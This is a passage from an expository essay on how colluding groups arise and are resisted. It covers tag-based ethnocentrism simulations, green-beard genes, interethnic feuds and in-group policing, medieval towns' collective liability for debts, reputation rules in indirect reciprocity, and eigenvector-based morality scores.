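A selfish mutant inside an ethnocentric cluster does best at first. It has the right colour, so it receives help from all four neighbours while giving none, which raises its chance of reproducing to 24%. No member of the group can punish this mimic. But its offspring settle beside it, and soon they are mostly refusing to help one another. Ethnocentrics of a different colour can then spread into the area. Hammond and Axelrod say that a selfish agent has more children than an ethnocentric neighbour but fewer grandchildren. Competition from other groups therefore limits cheating, as retaliation did in groups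 such as the collective strategy's. It takes longer than retaliation, and a group that has filled with cheats may lose its territory before it gets rid of them.

Cooperation takes hold in these simulations because neighbours are relatives, not because the same neighbours meet repeatedly. Kaznatcheev and Shultz tested this in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It* by placing offspring in random cells while agents went on playing with their four neighbours. Cooperation never took hold, with or without tags.

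When offspring stayed close to their parents, cooperation rose to about the same level with and without tags. The levels diverged after around 300 cycles, when the grid had filled up and clusters began to collide. Cooperation then declined without tags, unless the benefit of help was four times its cost. By the end, cooperation was more than 40 percentage points higher with tags when the benefit was twice the cost, but the difference was less than 10 points when the benefit was four times the cost. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that tags maintain cooperation but do not create it.

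If the benefit of help is k times its cost, helping benefits a lineage as long as at least one in every k agents it helps belongs to that lineage. A lineage can therefore help many outsiders when the benefit-to-cost ratio is high, but when the ratio is low, its agents have to be selective, and they can use colour to choose whom to help.

### Green beards and false beards

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible trait and makes them recognise and help others who have it. Such a gene could spread even if its carriers had no other genes in common, because each would be helping copies of the same gene. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example, so biologists call this the green-beard effect.

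Cooperation by visible mark can be exploited by individuals that carry the mark but don't help, which Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, call falsebeards. A true green-beard gene keeps the mark and the helping together, either because one gene produces both or because the genes responsible are closely linked. In Hammond and Axelrod's model, colour and behaviour are separate traits and mutate independently. When agents mix freely, selfish agents receive help from ethnocentrics of the same colour, and ethnocentrics make up less than a fifth of the final population.

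Free mixing does not always have this result. The mathematician Karl Sigmund describes models in which the link between mark and altruism is neither very tight nor very loose. In these models, cooperation survives by moving from one mark to another, as it moved between signals in the simulations by Abolhasani and colleagues. This is called "beard chromodynamics" because green beards may give way to red ones.

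A few green beards exist in nature. The fission yeast gene *gsf2* encodes a surface protein that makes cells stick together in clumps, which protect them from stress. According to *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, carriers stick preferentially to each other, but cells without the gene still lower the carriers' growth when the two grow together.

Other green beards harm those who lack them. Fire ant workers with a particular variant of the gene *Gp-9* can smell whether a prospective queen has it too, and behead her if she does not. Gardner and West show that a gene of this kind has to be common before selection favours it. Suppose a carrier pays a cost a to inflict harm d on each non-carrier it meets, in a large mixed population where carriers have a share p. The gene spreads only if d/a > (1 − p)/p, which means

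p > a/(a + d).

If the harm is three times the cost, a gene for attacking non-carriers spreads only when carriers make up more than a quarter of the population. Each attack reduces competition, but while carriers are rare, most of the benefit goes to other non-carriers. A gene for helping only fellow carriers spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, however rare its carriers are. Ethnocentric agents do not face the threshold either, because refusing to help an outsider saves them a cost.

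### Why ethnocentrics overtake humanitarians

Early in a run, humanitarians do about as well as ethnocentrics, and in roughly a third of runs they are clearly ahead for a while. The two strategies behave alike at this stage because most neighbours are still relatives of the same colour. Ethnocentrics pull ahead once the grid is full and agents of different colours meet more often.

*The Cognitive Cost of Ethnocentrism* (Kaznatcheev, 2010) discusses two explanations proposed by Shultz and colleagues. The direct hypothesis is that ethnocentrics exploit humanitarians of other colours, taking their help and giving none. Alternatively, ethnocentrics may be better at holding back free-riders, meaning selfish and traitorous agents.

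A simple calculation suggests that both can happen. Take an agent on the border between two colours, next to an empty cell that both sides could fill. It has two neighbours of its own colour and strategy, and one from the other side. With the standard payoffs, the chances of reproducing are:

| Border between | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 19% | 15% |
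| Ethnocentric and selfish | 16% | 12% |
| Humanitarian and selfish | 15% | 15% |
| Two humanitarian groups | 18% | 18% |
| Two ethnocentric groups | 16% | 16% |

Ethnocentrics lead both rivals by 4 points, while humanitarians only tie with selfish outsiders. If b is the benefit of help and c its cost, a humanitarian on the border with selfish outsiders gains 2(b − c) − c and a selfish agent gains b. The humanitarian is therefore ahead only when b is more than three times c, and the standard ratio is exactly three. When the cost doubles, humanitarians trail selfish outsiders (12% against 15%), but ethnocentrics still lead selfish outsiders (14% against 12%). This is consistent with the large effect of tags when the cost of helping is high.

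Leaving a strategy out of the model tests this more directly. Without ethnocentrics, humanitarians make up about 84% of the population against selfish and traitorous agents. Ethnocentrics facing the same two rivals make up about 89%. At the standard cost, then, humanitarians deal with free-riders nearly as well as ethnocentrics do, and they lose mainly because ethnocentrics exploit them.

Kaznatcheev and Shultz prefer a slightly different account, the dual direct hypothesis. They point out that cooperation also declines in the version without tags, where there are no ethnocentrics to cause it. They think humanitarians decline because the grid is crowded, and ethnocentrics avoid the same decline by living partly off humanitarians' help. This account fits better when helping is more costly. At the standard cost, unconditional cooperators make up 74% of the population in Hammond and Axelrod's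 version without tags, compared with 13% when they compete with ethnocentrics, so most of their loss is due to ethnocentrics. At double the cost, they fall to 14% even without ethnocentrics, which makes the dual direct hypothesis much more plausible.

### When refusing outsiders is self-protection

Ethnocentric agents count as a colluding group because they defect even against outsiders who would have cooperated. But they can see only an outsider's colour, not its strategy. At the end of a standard run, only humanitarians and traitors, about 15% of all agents, would help a stranger of another colour. If the outsiders an ethnocentric agent meets are typical of the population, about 85% of its refusals are to agents that would have refused it too. An ethnocentric agent need not be a bad actor, since its rule protects it from selfish outsiders as well as letting it exploit generous ones.

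Kaznatcheev tested what happens to that protection when distinguishing colours reduces an agent's chance of reproducing. The reduction applied to ethnocentric and traitorous agents, since telling colours apart takes some mental machinery. Humanitarians overtook ethnocentrics when the reduction reached about 0.4 percentage points, less than half of what an agent gave up to help one neighbour. But selfish agents then did about five times as well as they had in a world dominated by ethnocentrics, and the share of cooperative moves fell from 95.5% to 91.5% because the extra free-riding outweighed the humanitarians' help to other groups.

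These rates are higher than Hammond and Axelrod's 74%, probably because Kaznatcheev's settings left more of the grid empty and groups touched less often. The four-point drop shows that replacing ethnocentrics with humanitarians does not guarantee more cooperation, but it is hardly large enough to support Kaznatcheev's suggestion that ethnocentrism might be essential to human society.

*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) reports the opposite effect, that more cooperation evolves when groups are removed from Hammond and Axelrod's model. The cost of helping may explain much of the disagreement, since in Hammond and Axelrod's results tags made almost no difference at the standard cost but gave a large advantage when the cost was doubled. The argument that ethnocentrism supports cooperation therefore holds only where helping strangers is costly enough to let selfish agents take over.

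A tag's effect also depends on how often similar players already meet each other. *Evil green beards* (2014) compares populations that differ in this sorting. When sorting is weak, tags let cooperators find one another, and periods of cooperation alternate with periods of defection. When sorting is strong, cooperation could evolve without tags, and players instead use tags to withhold help from those whose tags differ from their own. Hammond and Axelrod's grid, where most neighbours are relatives, seems closer to the strong-sorting case at the standard cost.

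### Is it ethnocentrism or kinship?

About three quarters of neighbouring pairs in the standard model descend from the same immigrant. Among neighbours of the same colour, the figure is 89%, and only 5% of related neighbours differ in colour. Colour is therefore a good guide to kinship, and an ethnocentric agent mostly helps its relatives. In *Altruism via kin-selection strategies that rely on arbitrary tags*, Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004) presented an earlier version of their model as a case of kin selection, in which a gene for altruism spreads because it benefits relatives who also carry it.

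Gardner and West distinguish green beards from kin recognition. A green-beard gene makes its carriers recognise other carriers, whatever the rest of their genomes are like. In kin recognition, individuals use a shared mark to find relatives, who are likely to share the gene for helping along with their other genes. Dawkins called this the armpit effect, after the rule of being kind to those who smell like oneself. Colours in Hammond and Axelrod's model fit the armpit effect better, because only common descent connects an agent's colour with its behaviour.

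Two changes to the model show that favouring one's own colour succeeds only while colour indicates kinship and agents have nothing more accurate to go on. If enough offspring change colour, it stops being a guide to kinship, and humanitarians overtake ethnocentrics once about 30% of offspring change. If some agents can recognise relatives directly, those that help only relatives make up 76% of the population and ethnocentrics 16%.

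This makes the model a poor explanation of loyalty among members of a large ethnic group, most of whom are not close relatives and will never meet. Ethnocentrism also depends on small neighbourhoods. Ethnocentrics do best when each agent has six neighbours, and with sixteen they are no more common than selfish agents. Gardner and West likewise doubt that green beards matter much in humans. The model is more convincing about how a colluding group might begin. A few relatives who help one another can establish themselves among selfish strangers, and a crude mark is enough to protect them once other groups arrive.

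### When agents mix or move

Mixing weakens the groups because they depend on relatives living together. When Hammond and Axelrod made half of all interactions random instead of local, cooperation fell from 74% to 58% with tags and from 75% to 44% without them. Ethnocentrism thus survives partial mixing better than unconditional cooperation does, but nothing in the model, including tags, sustains cooperation when mixing is complete.

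Tag-based cooperation can also fail when agents stay in place. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) models agents playing the snowdrift game, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, so it is better to cooperate with a defector than to defect too. Agents copy the strategies of more successful opponents, and some cells are permanently uninhabitable. When there were many tags, a low cost of cooperating and fairly scattered empty cells, unconditional cooperators displaced ethnocentrics, even when the starting conditions favoured their rivals. This is probably because few neighbours share a tag when there are many tags, so ethnocentrics mostly defect against one another and get the worst payoff. The result may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is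 the better reply to a defector.

In *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) gave the agents in Hammond and Axelrod's model memories and a fixed chance, in every cycle, of moving to a random empty cell. Some agents judged others by group, as before, or by how the last member of that group had treated them. Other agents ignored colour and responded to each individual's last move towards them. Agents could inherit either approach.

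When nobody moved, about 75% of agents judged others by group, and most of those were ethnocentric. Once the chance of moving exceeded 2% per cycle, about 80% judged others as individuals, and roughly 70% of those played tit-for-tat. Both approaches were available in every run, so the difference came from movement, which broke up the clusters. Ethnocentrics then had fewer relatives to help them, and colour predicted a stranger's behaviour less well.

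A little movement is enough to have this effect. With a 10% chance of dying and a 2% chance of moving in each cycle, only about 15% of agents ever move. But tit-for-tat depends on repeated meetings. When the chance of moving was above 10%, so that nearly half of all agents moved at least once, cooperation broke down and most agents defected. Reciprocators therefore replaced ethnocentrics only when there was enough movement to mix the groups but individuals still had time to get to know their neighbours.

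De and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the United States, measuring each state's mobility by the share of its residents who were born elsewhere. People in more mobile states were more interested in other cultures (a correlation of 0.61) and less likely to agree that Americans should always buy American products (−0.65). The correlations cover only 50 states, and they may arise because open-minded people are more willing to move. Attitudes to imports are also a weak measure of hostility to other groups, so the simulation remains the better evidence that mobility weakens ethnocentrism.

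## Feuds and in-group policing: when outsiders can identify only the group

Players can judge strangers as individuals only if they can tell them apart, and people often can't do this across ethnic boundaries. They know who in their own community keeps promises, but may know only a stranger's group. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled this situation in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). They wanted to explain why neighbouring ethnic groups live in peace much more often than they fight, although some individuals always cheat or injure people from the other group.

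Their model has two groups of equal size. In each round, players are paired at random, within or across groups, to play a prisoner's dilemma. Players know the record of everyone in their own group. They can tell that an outsider belongs to the other group, but not which member it is, so a player cheated by an outsider can't identify the culprit later. Tit-for-tat between individuals therefore works within each group but not between groups.

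### Two ways to keep the peace

Fearon and Laitin found two kinds of equilibrium in which the groups cooperate. In a spiral equilibrium, a single offence across the boundary makes members of both groups defect whenever they meet someone from the other side. Players cooperate because they fear starting such a feud. With in-group policing, the victim's group keeps cooperating after an offence. The offender's group knows who was responsible and punishes that player as if the victim had been one of its own.

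The patience players need depends on q, the share of their meetings that are with outsiders. The following thresholds come from a simplified version of the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, not from Fearon and Laitin's article.

Suppose an offence starts a permanent feud. The offender gains T − R = 2 at once and loses R − P = 2 in every later meeting with an outsider. The fear of a feud deters it if 2qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which gives

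δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

Under policing, suppose the offender must cooperate in the next round with any fellow member it meets, while that member defects. If the offender refuses, or cheats another outsider, it owes a further round of punishment. Otherwise the group forgives it. The punishment costs R − S = 3, but only if the offender's next partner is a fellow member, which has probability 1 − q. The condition is therefore

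δ ≥ 2/(3(1 − q)).

| Share of meetings with outsiders | Patience needed for a spiral | Patience needed for policing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.67 | impossible |

The threat of a spiraling feud does little to deter players who rarely deal with the other group, so in-group policing is better suited to close communities with occasional contact. Feuds are better suited to groups that trade constantly, because players who spend most of their time dealing with outsiders have little to lose from punishment by their own group.

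A group could also punish offenders by defecting against them permanently. This deters less patient players, but the group cannot punish an exile any further. Outsiders cannot tell an exile from other members and go on cooperating, so the exile can cheat all of them. It gains 2 in each meeting with an outsider and loses 2 in each meeting with a former fellow member, so exile deters players only if more than half of all meetings take place within the group.

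### What a single mistake does

Suppose two groups have 100 members each, a tenth of all meetings are between members of different groups, and 1% of moves are accidental defections. In each round, about ten pairs from different groups meet and make 20 moves, so the chance of at least one accidental defection is 18%. If every accident starts a permanent feud, cooperation between the groups lasts five or six rounds on average.

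A peace this short does not deter cheating. It is worth only 0.2 points a round to each player, so an honest player can expect about 0.9 points before it collapses, whereas cheating an outsider brings 2 at once. Even very patient players will therefore cheat. Shorter feuds would not help, because they deter less. Spirals work better in small groups, where accidents are rarer. With ten members on each side, the remaining peace is worth nearly 10 points.

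Under in-group policing, a player who defects by accident is punished by their own group for one round, and the groups go on cooperating. At the same error rate, only about one player in a thousand is being punished in any round for an offence against an outsider. But victims have to refrain from retaliating and trust people they cannot identify to punish the culprit out of their sight. In the simplified game, the punishers have a reason to do it, since they get 5 from an offender who must cooperate. In a real community, people may have to punish a friend or relative for wronging a stranger.

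### When a group shields its offenders

A colluding group doesn't treat cheating an outsider as an offence, so its members won't punish anyone for it. The victims can either put up with the cheating or retaliate against every member they meet.

Once outsiders retaliate, even a member that has always dealt honestly with them does better to defect, because it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. It then behaves like the guilty members, which seems to confirm the outsiders' suspicions.

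Retaliation also makes members more dependent on one another. In peacetime, an expelled member can still earn 3 from each outsider. During a feud, outsiders treat the exile as an enemy, so it earns only 1 from each of them, the same as from each member of its former group. This makes expulsion a greater threat, which the group can use against members who want to make peace.

Hugh-Jones and Zultan (2012), in *Reputation and Cooperation in Defense*, review evidence that hostility from outside increases cooperation within a group. In one experiment, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis divided participants into two groups and created a situation in which one suffered discrimination. Members of that group then cooperated with each other in a prisoner's dilemma more often than members of the other group did.

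Hugh-Jones and Zultan explain such solidarity as a way to deter attackers. In their model, an attacker picks a random member of a group, and another random member can help the victim at some loss to themselves. Members of strong groups always help, while members of other groups care only about themselves. An attacker gains less when someone helps the victim, but it cannot see which kind of group it faces. It therefore tests the group with a first attack and moves on if someone helps the victim.

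Selfish members therefore have a reason to help, because one refusal reveals that the group is not strong. The attacker then stays, nobody can drive it away, and all helping stops. If an unaided victim loses A and the group has N members, each member faces a 1/N chance of losing A in every later round. When the attacker can stay for a very long time, a selfish member will help at any cost up to about

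δ/(1 − δ) × A/N.

In a group of 100 with δ = 0.99, this is almost A, so members will accept nearly as large a loss to protect a stranger in their group as to avoid an attack on themselves. This holds even if very few groups are strong.

These attackers are looking for easy gains. People who retaliate for past offences may be more determined, so they are probably harder for a group to drive off than the model implies. The model still suggests that pressure on a single member can be more effective than retaliation against the whole group, because the group's defence collapses as soon as one member fails to help. Laws that reward informers exploit a similar weakness in price cartels.

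### Hostility between groups that never colluded

Collective retaliation can also set two groups against each other even if neither began by colluding. Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, simulated 1,000 agents, each connected to ten random neighbours and assigned at random to one of two groups. Helping a neighbour lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised the neighbour's by 3. The agents had no loyalty to their group and heard no gossip.

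Each agent tracked how often a neighbour cooperated when the agent itself cooperated and when it defected. It cooperated if the first estimate exceeded the second by more than 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit. At first almost all agents defected to exploit others. They soon learned that others responded to defection by defecting, and cooperation settled at about 84%, with no difference between the groups.

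Montrey and Shultz then made the agents treat all members of the other group as one individual, a bias psychologists call outgroup homogeneity. Cooperation between groups rose quickly and then collapsed, while cooperation within groups survived. If an outsider defected, even by accident, an agent lowered its opinion of the whole group and began defecting against its other members. Those members saw this as unprovoked hostility and retaliated against the agent's group.

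From outside, the result looks like two colluding groups, although every agent would have cooperated with any neighbour it believed to be cooperative. Dividing the population into more groups reduced favouritism, because each agent had fewer neighbours from any one group to retaliate against. A higher benefit from cooperation also reduced it. Giving agents fewer neighbours reduced favouritism when there were 20 groups, but with two groups it remained high even when each agent had only three neighbours.

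The agents could not ask the other group to deal with an offender, so the simulation leaves out the in-group policing in Fearon and Laitin's second equilibrium. Medieval merchants developed a way to make such requests and backed them with the threat of collective retaliation.

### Towns that answered for their merchants' debts

Long-distance trade grew in Europe for about three centuries before the mid-1300s, although no impartial court had authority over merchants from different towns. The economic historian Avner Greif argues in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis* that these merchants relied on what he calls the community responsibility system, in which a whole town was liable for each member's debts.

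Suppose a merchant from Pisa borrowed money in Florence and went home without repaying it. The lender complained to the Florentine court, which checked the claim, seized the goods of all Pisan merchants in the city and demanded compensation from Pisa. Pisa's court then examined the claim. If it agreed, it made the debtor pay the compensation and costs, and Florence released the goods. Each court served its own merchants, but Pisa's court had reason to punish a guilty Pisan because other Pisan merchants wanted to keep trading with Florence.

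In Greif's model, this works under two conditions. Future trade and the seized goods must together be worth more to the debtor's town than the compensation and the costs of the dispute. Future lending must be worth more to the lender's town than keeping everything it could seize. If both hold, even a merchant on his last journey repays his debts, because his younger neighbours still have future trade to lose and they control the court that can fine him.

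The English charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272) set out how each town policed its own members. If a member defaulted and another town seized his neighbour's goods as a result, he had to compensate the neighbour. If he didn't pay, he lost his property and his place in the community.

Courts could also disagree honestly. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice told the Florentine court that the heirs of a Pisan, Ubaldo Viscount, owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and Florence granted her request for retaliation. Such conflicts interrupted trade for a limited time, then ended even if the creditor had not been fully repaid. Greif argues that they had to be costly to both sides to discourage abuse. If a town always paid when another court demanded it, that court would profit from false claims, and a town that lost nothing by refusing would shield its debtors.

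The system was widespread. Of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence had signed by 1300, 33 regulate its use. Treaties don't necessarily show what towns did, but the Florentine records also include 36 cases of disputes, seizures or suspended trade between 1280 and 1298. People with no part in the debts suffered too. University students in Bologna were already asking for immunity from seizures in 1155.

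This collective punishment turned merchants against the debtor rather than uniting them behind him. The debtor's town knew who he was, could end the retaliation by paying a fixed sum, and could recover that sum from him. The same threat would not have worked on a town that earned more by cheating foreigners than by trading with them, because Greif's first condition would not have held.

As trade grew, losing future business became enough of a threat by itself, and towns relied less on seizing goods. By the early fourteenth century, Florence normally gave foreign merchants a month to leave with their property before retaliation began.

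### Why the towns gave it up

Larger towns and more trade made it harder to tell which community someone belonged to. In 1275 the court of the fair at St Ives, in England, held merchants from Leicester liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry. The merchants swore that he had never belonged to their community. Coventry then appeared at the fair, admitted that he came from Leicester, and sued his accusers. People living near a town could also pass as townsmen, cheat a foreign merchant and go back to the countryside, where the town's court had no authority.

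English merchants could avoid the community responsibility system by registering their debts with the royal chancery for a fee. The surviving rolls contain one such debt for 1257 and 43 for 1271. Greif takes the increase as a sign that the system was failing, though the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

Members' interests also diverged, because rich merchants could borrow on their own reputations and had goods abroad that a foreign court might seize over a poorer neighbour's debt. After they gained control of Florence, they negotiated treaties to end the system for commercial debts. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most towns in several Italian regions agreed to abolish it. Greif (2002) concludes that the system contributed to its own decline, because the growth it encouraged made it less efficient and weakened its political support.

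The replacement for collective liability depended on whether a ruler could enforce debts. Parliament abolished collective liability for debt in England in 1275. According to a statute of 1283, lenders had become poorer because they had no quick way to recover their money. Further statutes gradually made individuals liable for their own debts, with property as security. Germany had no ruler strong enough to do this, and merchants there could hire a lord with mercenaries to make a town pay. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

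Using a theoretical model, Masten and Prüfer (2014, *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*) find that communities and courts tend to support different kinds of transaction, but that courts make community enforcement less effective. A state that wants individual liability therefore needs courts good enough to replace the community enforcement they weaken.

### Rules for judging other players

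Where no court decides who is at fault, people can fall back on indirect reciprocity, which requires a rule for deciding what counts as behaving well towards others. The usual models use a simple game in which one player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a benefit b, which is larger than c. Observers then label the donor good or bad. Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, compares four main rules:

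| Rule | Helps a good player | Refuses a good player | Helps a bad player | Refuses a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring, a donor's reputation depends only on whether they helped. Its weakness is that anyone who refuses to help a cheat gets a bad reputation. Under standing, players can refuse to help a cheat and keep their good reputation. Stern judging also allows this, but it gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a cheat. Under shunning, anyone who deals with a player who has a bad reputation gets one too, whether they help or refuse.

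Stern judging can quickly isolate a colluding group if everyone shares the same information. If a member refuses to help a good outsider, observers label that member bad. A second member that helps the first, as the group expects, also becomes bad, even without having met an outsider. So does anyone who helps the second member. Outsiders can refuse to help all of them and remain good. A member can recover its reputation by refusing to help a bad member or by helping a good outsider, but loses it again the next time it helps a bad member.

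Take b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose each player in a pair has one chance to help the other. If outsiders help everyone, a colluder earns 3 from each outsider and 2 from each fellow member, while an outsider loses 1 to each colluder and earns 2 from each other outsider. Colluders therefore earn more than outsiders whatever the group's size. Once outsiders refuse to help colluders, every player earns 2 from each member of their own side and nothing from the other side. Colluders must then make up half the population to break even, as in long matches between colluders and tit-for-tat players.

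This isolation also harms members who deal honestly with outsiders, because they get a bad reputation for helping a relative who doesn't. Under standing, such a member would keep its good reputation until it too refused to help a good player. Standing is fairer to honest members, but it isolates a group more slowly, because outsiders keep helping each colluder until they learn of an offence by that player.

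### When observers know only the group

Masuda also examines what happens when outsiders don't know individual reputations and give each group a single reputation instead. Players decide whether to help a fellow member based on that member's personal reputation, and whether to help an outsider based on the reputation of the outsider's group. The model uses separate rules for how a group judges its members' dealings with each other, how it judges their dealings with outsiders, and how outsiders judge the group.

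Masuda tested all 4,096 combinations of rules with 16 ways of acting on reputations, and looked for those that neither a single newcomer nor a group of newcomers could invade. When group members always helped one another, three outcomes were possible. The payoffs here assume that b = 3, c = 1 and half of all meetings take place within the group.

| Outcome | How outsiders judge the group | How the group judges members' dealings with outsiders | Average payoff |
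|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Standing or stern judging | Standing, stern judging or shunning | 2 |
| Outsiders receive help half the time | Image scoring or shunning | Standing or stern judging | 1.5 |
| Outsiders never receive help | Any rule | Refusing outsiders is good | 1 |

The half-hearted outcome arises because, under both image scoring and shunning, players get a bad label for refusing to help a bad group. If an error gives one group a bad label, another group refuses to help it and gets a bad label too. Errors in the other direction spread in the same way, so at any time about half the groups have a good label. Under standing and stern judging, a good group can refuse to help a bad one and keep its good label, which stops the error from spreading.

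Full cooperation works like in-group policing. In Masuda's model, groups are infinitely large, so one member's refusal to help doesn't affect the group's label, and only fellow members can punish the refusal. A player who never helps saves c in each round but loses the help of fellow members, worth b times the share of meetings within the group. Cooperation can last only if this loss is greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of meetings must be within the group.

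A group of colluders could invade a fully cooperative population if outsiders ignored how the group treated other groups. When outsiders judge groups by the "standing" or "stern judging" rule, the colluding group is labeled bad and outsiders stop helping it.

Total favouritism requires members to condemn refusal to cooperate inside the group and approve of it across the boundary, so it is impossible if a group has to use the same rule for both. If everyone uses one rule for all three kinds of judgement, only full cooperation survives, under standing or stern judging. These results show which arrangements can last once established. Masuda did not model how the arrangements arise, so the results do not show which one a real population would reach.

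### How separate gossip turns the rule on outsiders

Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, found that favouritism can emerge even when players apply the same standard to every group. In their model, players help those with a good reputation, whichever group they belong to, but information about reputations circulates only within each group. The resulting favouritism is strong under stern judging.

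The same rule that isolates colluders can explain why. Suppose a colluder cheats an outsider and then tells its own group that the outsider is bad. The colluder's refusal to help now looks justified in the group's records. When another outsider, who knows the truth, helps the victim, the group labels that outsider bad too. Since outsiders keep helping one another, the label can spread to nearly all of them. An honest mistake in the group's gossip would have the same effect as the lie.

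Meanwhile, the outsiders have labelled the colluder bad, followed by the members who helped it. Each side now refuses to help the other, and both are correctly following the same rule given their own information. If someone tries to make peace by helping a player on the other side, their own side labels them bad for helping a bad player. Under the standing rule, the lie would do less damage, because an outsider who helped the victim would not become bad for doing so.

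Stern judging requires observers to consider the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. Experiments on whether real people do this have given mixed results, as Tateishi and Imada (2026) note in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*. They hypothesize that people pay more attention to the recipient's reputation when judging dealings within their own group than when judging dealings within another. If so, people would more easily excuse a member of their own group for refusing to help a cheat than they would an outsider who did the same.

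People may also favour their group because their reputation matters there. *Bounded generalized reciprocity*, a theory developed by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, holds that people expect fellow members to cooperate, and want a good reputation among them in the hope of getting help later from someone in the group, not necessarily the person they helped. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* reviews this theory among other explanations. If the theory is right, people should treat outsiders better when outsiders can affect their reputation. Online trust scores let outsiders do so by combining ratings from many users, but a colluding group can submit ratings too.

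## Reputation scores computed from who trusts whom

Giving trustworthy raters more weight can limit a colluding group's influence on online trust scores, but it requires knowing who is trustworthy, which is what the scores are supposed to establish. Search engines faced the same circular problem in the 1990s. PageRank, the method behind Google, treats a web page as important if important pages link to it, and uses linear algebra to find scores for all pages at once that fit this definition.

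In the blog post *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014) applied the same mathematics to morality. He started by defining a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones.

### Finding scores that fit the definition

Everyone starts with the same credit, and a computer then updates the scores repeatedly. Each update works as follows:

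new score of A = sum over all players B of (A's cooperation with B) × (B's score)

Cooperating with a high scorer raises a player's score more than cooperating with a low scorer. Only the proportions between scores matter, and after enough updates they normally settle. Each further update then multiplies every score by the same number. The settled list of scores is called an eigenvector of the table of cooperation rates, and the number is its eigenvalue. A table can have several eigenvectors, and repeated updating normally leads to the one with the largest eigenvalue.

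In *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* (2014), Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark tested two versions of the score on prisoner's dilemma strategies. In "eigenjesus", cooperation rates run from 0 to 1, so a player gains no credit by defecting and never loses credit by cooperating. In "eigenmoses", they run from −1 to 1, so a player gains credit by defecting against someone with a negative score and loses credit by cooperating with them, much as under the stern judging rule. Singer-Clark presents the measures as a way to analyse different moral views, without arguing for one.

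The Axelrod software library includes both measures, and its guide *Calculate Morality Metrics* applies them to a tournament of four strategies:

| Strategy | Cooperation with the other three | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 100% | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Tit-for-tat | 67% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grim trigger | 67% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Always-defect | 0% | 0 | −0.37 |

The eigenjesus column is easy to check. If always-defect starts with a score of 0 and the other three strategies start with 1 each, an update raises each of those three to 3, because each cooperates with all three cooperative players, counting itself. Always-defect stays at 0, so the proportions do not change. The library reports 0.58 instead of 1 because it scales the scores so that their squares add up to 1.

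Unconditional cooperation ties for first place here because cooperating with always-defect has no effect on its score. Under eigenmoses, cooperating with always-defect lowers a strategy's score, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger gain by refusing to do so.

In Singer-Clark's own tournament, which had a wider mix of strategies, always-defect came last on both eigenjesus and eigenmoses. Aaronson reports that unconditional cooperation had the highest eigenjesus score, with tit-for-tat in the middle and its more generous variants above it. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, had the highest eigenmoses score. Tit-for-tat came sixth on that measure, and unconditional cooperation fell below the median.

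These rankings match most people's intuitions fairly well, but none of the strategies belonged to a group. Each player also knew only how its partners had treated it, so it could not refuse to cooperate with a partner for mistreating someone else.

### Six players against four

Suppose ten players are split into a block of six and a block of four. Players always cooperate with others in their own block and always defect against players in the other. Every player starts with a score of 1 and is counted as cooperating with its own copy.

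If defection counts as 0, each member of the large block has 6 points after one update and each member of the small block has 4. After two updates they have 36 and 16. The ratio of the small block's score to the large block's is (4/6)^k after k updates, so it shrinks towards zero. If defection counts as −1, the first update gives each member of the large block 6 − 4 = 2 points and each member of the small block 4 − 6 = −2. After the second update they have 20 and −20.

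| Updates | Small block's relative score, defection counts as 0 | Small block's relative score, defection counts as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | −100% |
| 2 | 44% | −100% |
| 5 | 13% | −100% |
| 10 | 1.7% | −100% |

Eigenmoses therefore scores the four players as exactly as bad as the six are good, and it would do the same with 51 players against 49. With two equal blocks, eigenjesus gives everyone the same score and eigenmoses gives everyone zero.

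The scores do not depend on who began the hostility, because the table records only how often each player cooperated. Suppose the six are a colluding group and the four are tit-for-tat players, who cooperate with each colluder once at the start of a 200-round match and then retaliate. That one move gives the four a cooperation rate of 0.005 with the colluders, which raises their eigenjesus score from zero to 1.5% of the colluders' score. If the four are the colluders instead, their score is zero, which is the right result. A colluding group gets the best moral score once it has more than half the players, which is also the share at which its members earn more points in the game than tit-for-tat players in long matches.

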